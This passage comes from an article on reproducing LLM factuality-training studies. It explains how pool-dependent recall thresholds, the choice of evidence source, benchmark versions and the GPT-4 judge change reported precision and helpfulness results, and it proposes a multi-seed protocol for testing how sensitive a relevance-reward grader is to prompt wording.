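The number of facts needed for full recall, K, had a similar effect. Because K is the median claim count of a pool of models, a model's score depended on which others were in the pool. K was 5 when the pool included five versions of FAITH, which wrote one-sentence biographies, and 29 when it contained a single model. The model trained without the relevance reward stayed ahead of the untrained one at every K tested, by 0.016 to 0.032. But when a later version of the model joined the pool and raised K from 20 to 23, that version's one significant gain over the untrained model disappeared.

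Changing the evidence did alter the ranking, although the answers and the verifier stayed the same. The combined-reward model's precision on biographies was slightly lower than the untrained model's with web search, but significantly higher with only the person's Wikipedia article as evidence. The article supported only about two-fifths of the claims that web search had supported, and the verifier reached the same verdict with both sources on about three-quarters of each long-answer model's claims.

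Neither source is clearly better. A Wikipedia article leaves out many true facts about a person, so an answer may have low precision only because it includes facts the article omits. Web search covers more, but it can support general statements, such as what garden designers do, that would not appear in an article about a particular designer. This might explain why the trained model did relatively better with Wikipedia, though Amatya and colleagues did not test that. A result from one source of evidence is not enough to establish a small difference in precision.

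The benchmark's questions can also change the scores. When Amatya and colleagues tested FactAlign, the available version of LongFact contained prompts that its developers had regenerated in 2026. The same models' scores on this version differed by about 19 points from their scores on the earlier one. A precision figure from one paper is therefore a poor baseline for another, even when both papers use a benchmark with the same name.

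Claims about helpfulness can be just as fragile. The FLAME paper reported a 51.2% win rate against a model with standard training and concluded that factuality training had not made the model less helpful. When Amatya and colleagues retrained both models and used a newer GPT-4 judge, the win rate was 37.7%. They also had to replace FLAME's unreleased reward models, so they could not tell how much of the difference came from the judge. Xilun Chen and colleagues also relied on a win rate slightly above 50% from one judge when they claimed that their method did not reduce helpfulness.

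### How to measure prompt sensitivity

None of these studies measured how much a different relevance prompt would change the trained model. As a first step, which would need no training, researchers could save four answers to each prompt and one reference answer from the base model, then have the grader judge them under several wordings of the relevance prompt. They would need to keep the reference fixed because Chen and colleagues' grader normally generates a new one for each comparison, which could change the verdict by itself.

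One new wording of the grader prompt could closely paraphrase the original, another could omit the instruction not to verify facts, and a third could ask only which answer better addresses the question. Running the original prompt twice would show how often verdicts change by chance. The most useful measure would be how often a new wording changes which answer GRPO reinforces most within a group. The researchers could also check whether wins under each wording correlate with length, headings, supported claims or on-topic claims. A few pairs with a clear right choice, such as a short answer about Leon Wildes against a long one about immigration law, would show whether the grader under each wording rejects the off-topic detail that the relevance reward should prevent.

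Stable verdicts on the saved answers would be encouraging but not enough, because training can produce answers unlike any of the saved ones. The second step would be to train models with several of the wordings, keeping everything else the same. Each wording would need at least three runs with different random seeds, which control the random choices made during training. Otherwise, researchers could mistake ordinary variation between runs for an effect of the prompt. Amatya and colleagues' two runs, one with the relevance reward and one without, had almost the same average scores but received different grades on about a fifth of the short questions.

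Testing three wordings with three seeds each would take nine training runs. Short runs like those in the reproduction would use less compute, but the relevance reward had almost no measurable effect there, so changing its wording would probably have none either. The choice of test prompts alone could also produce a win-rate difference of less than roughly three points between two models.

The final comparison should use several graders and count the supported claims that are on topic. People should also judge a sample of the answers without knowing which wording produced them, because automatic scores could show that the wordings lead to different models but not which model gives better answers.
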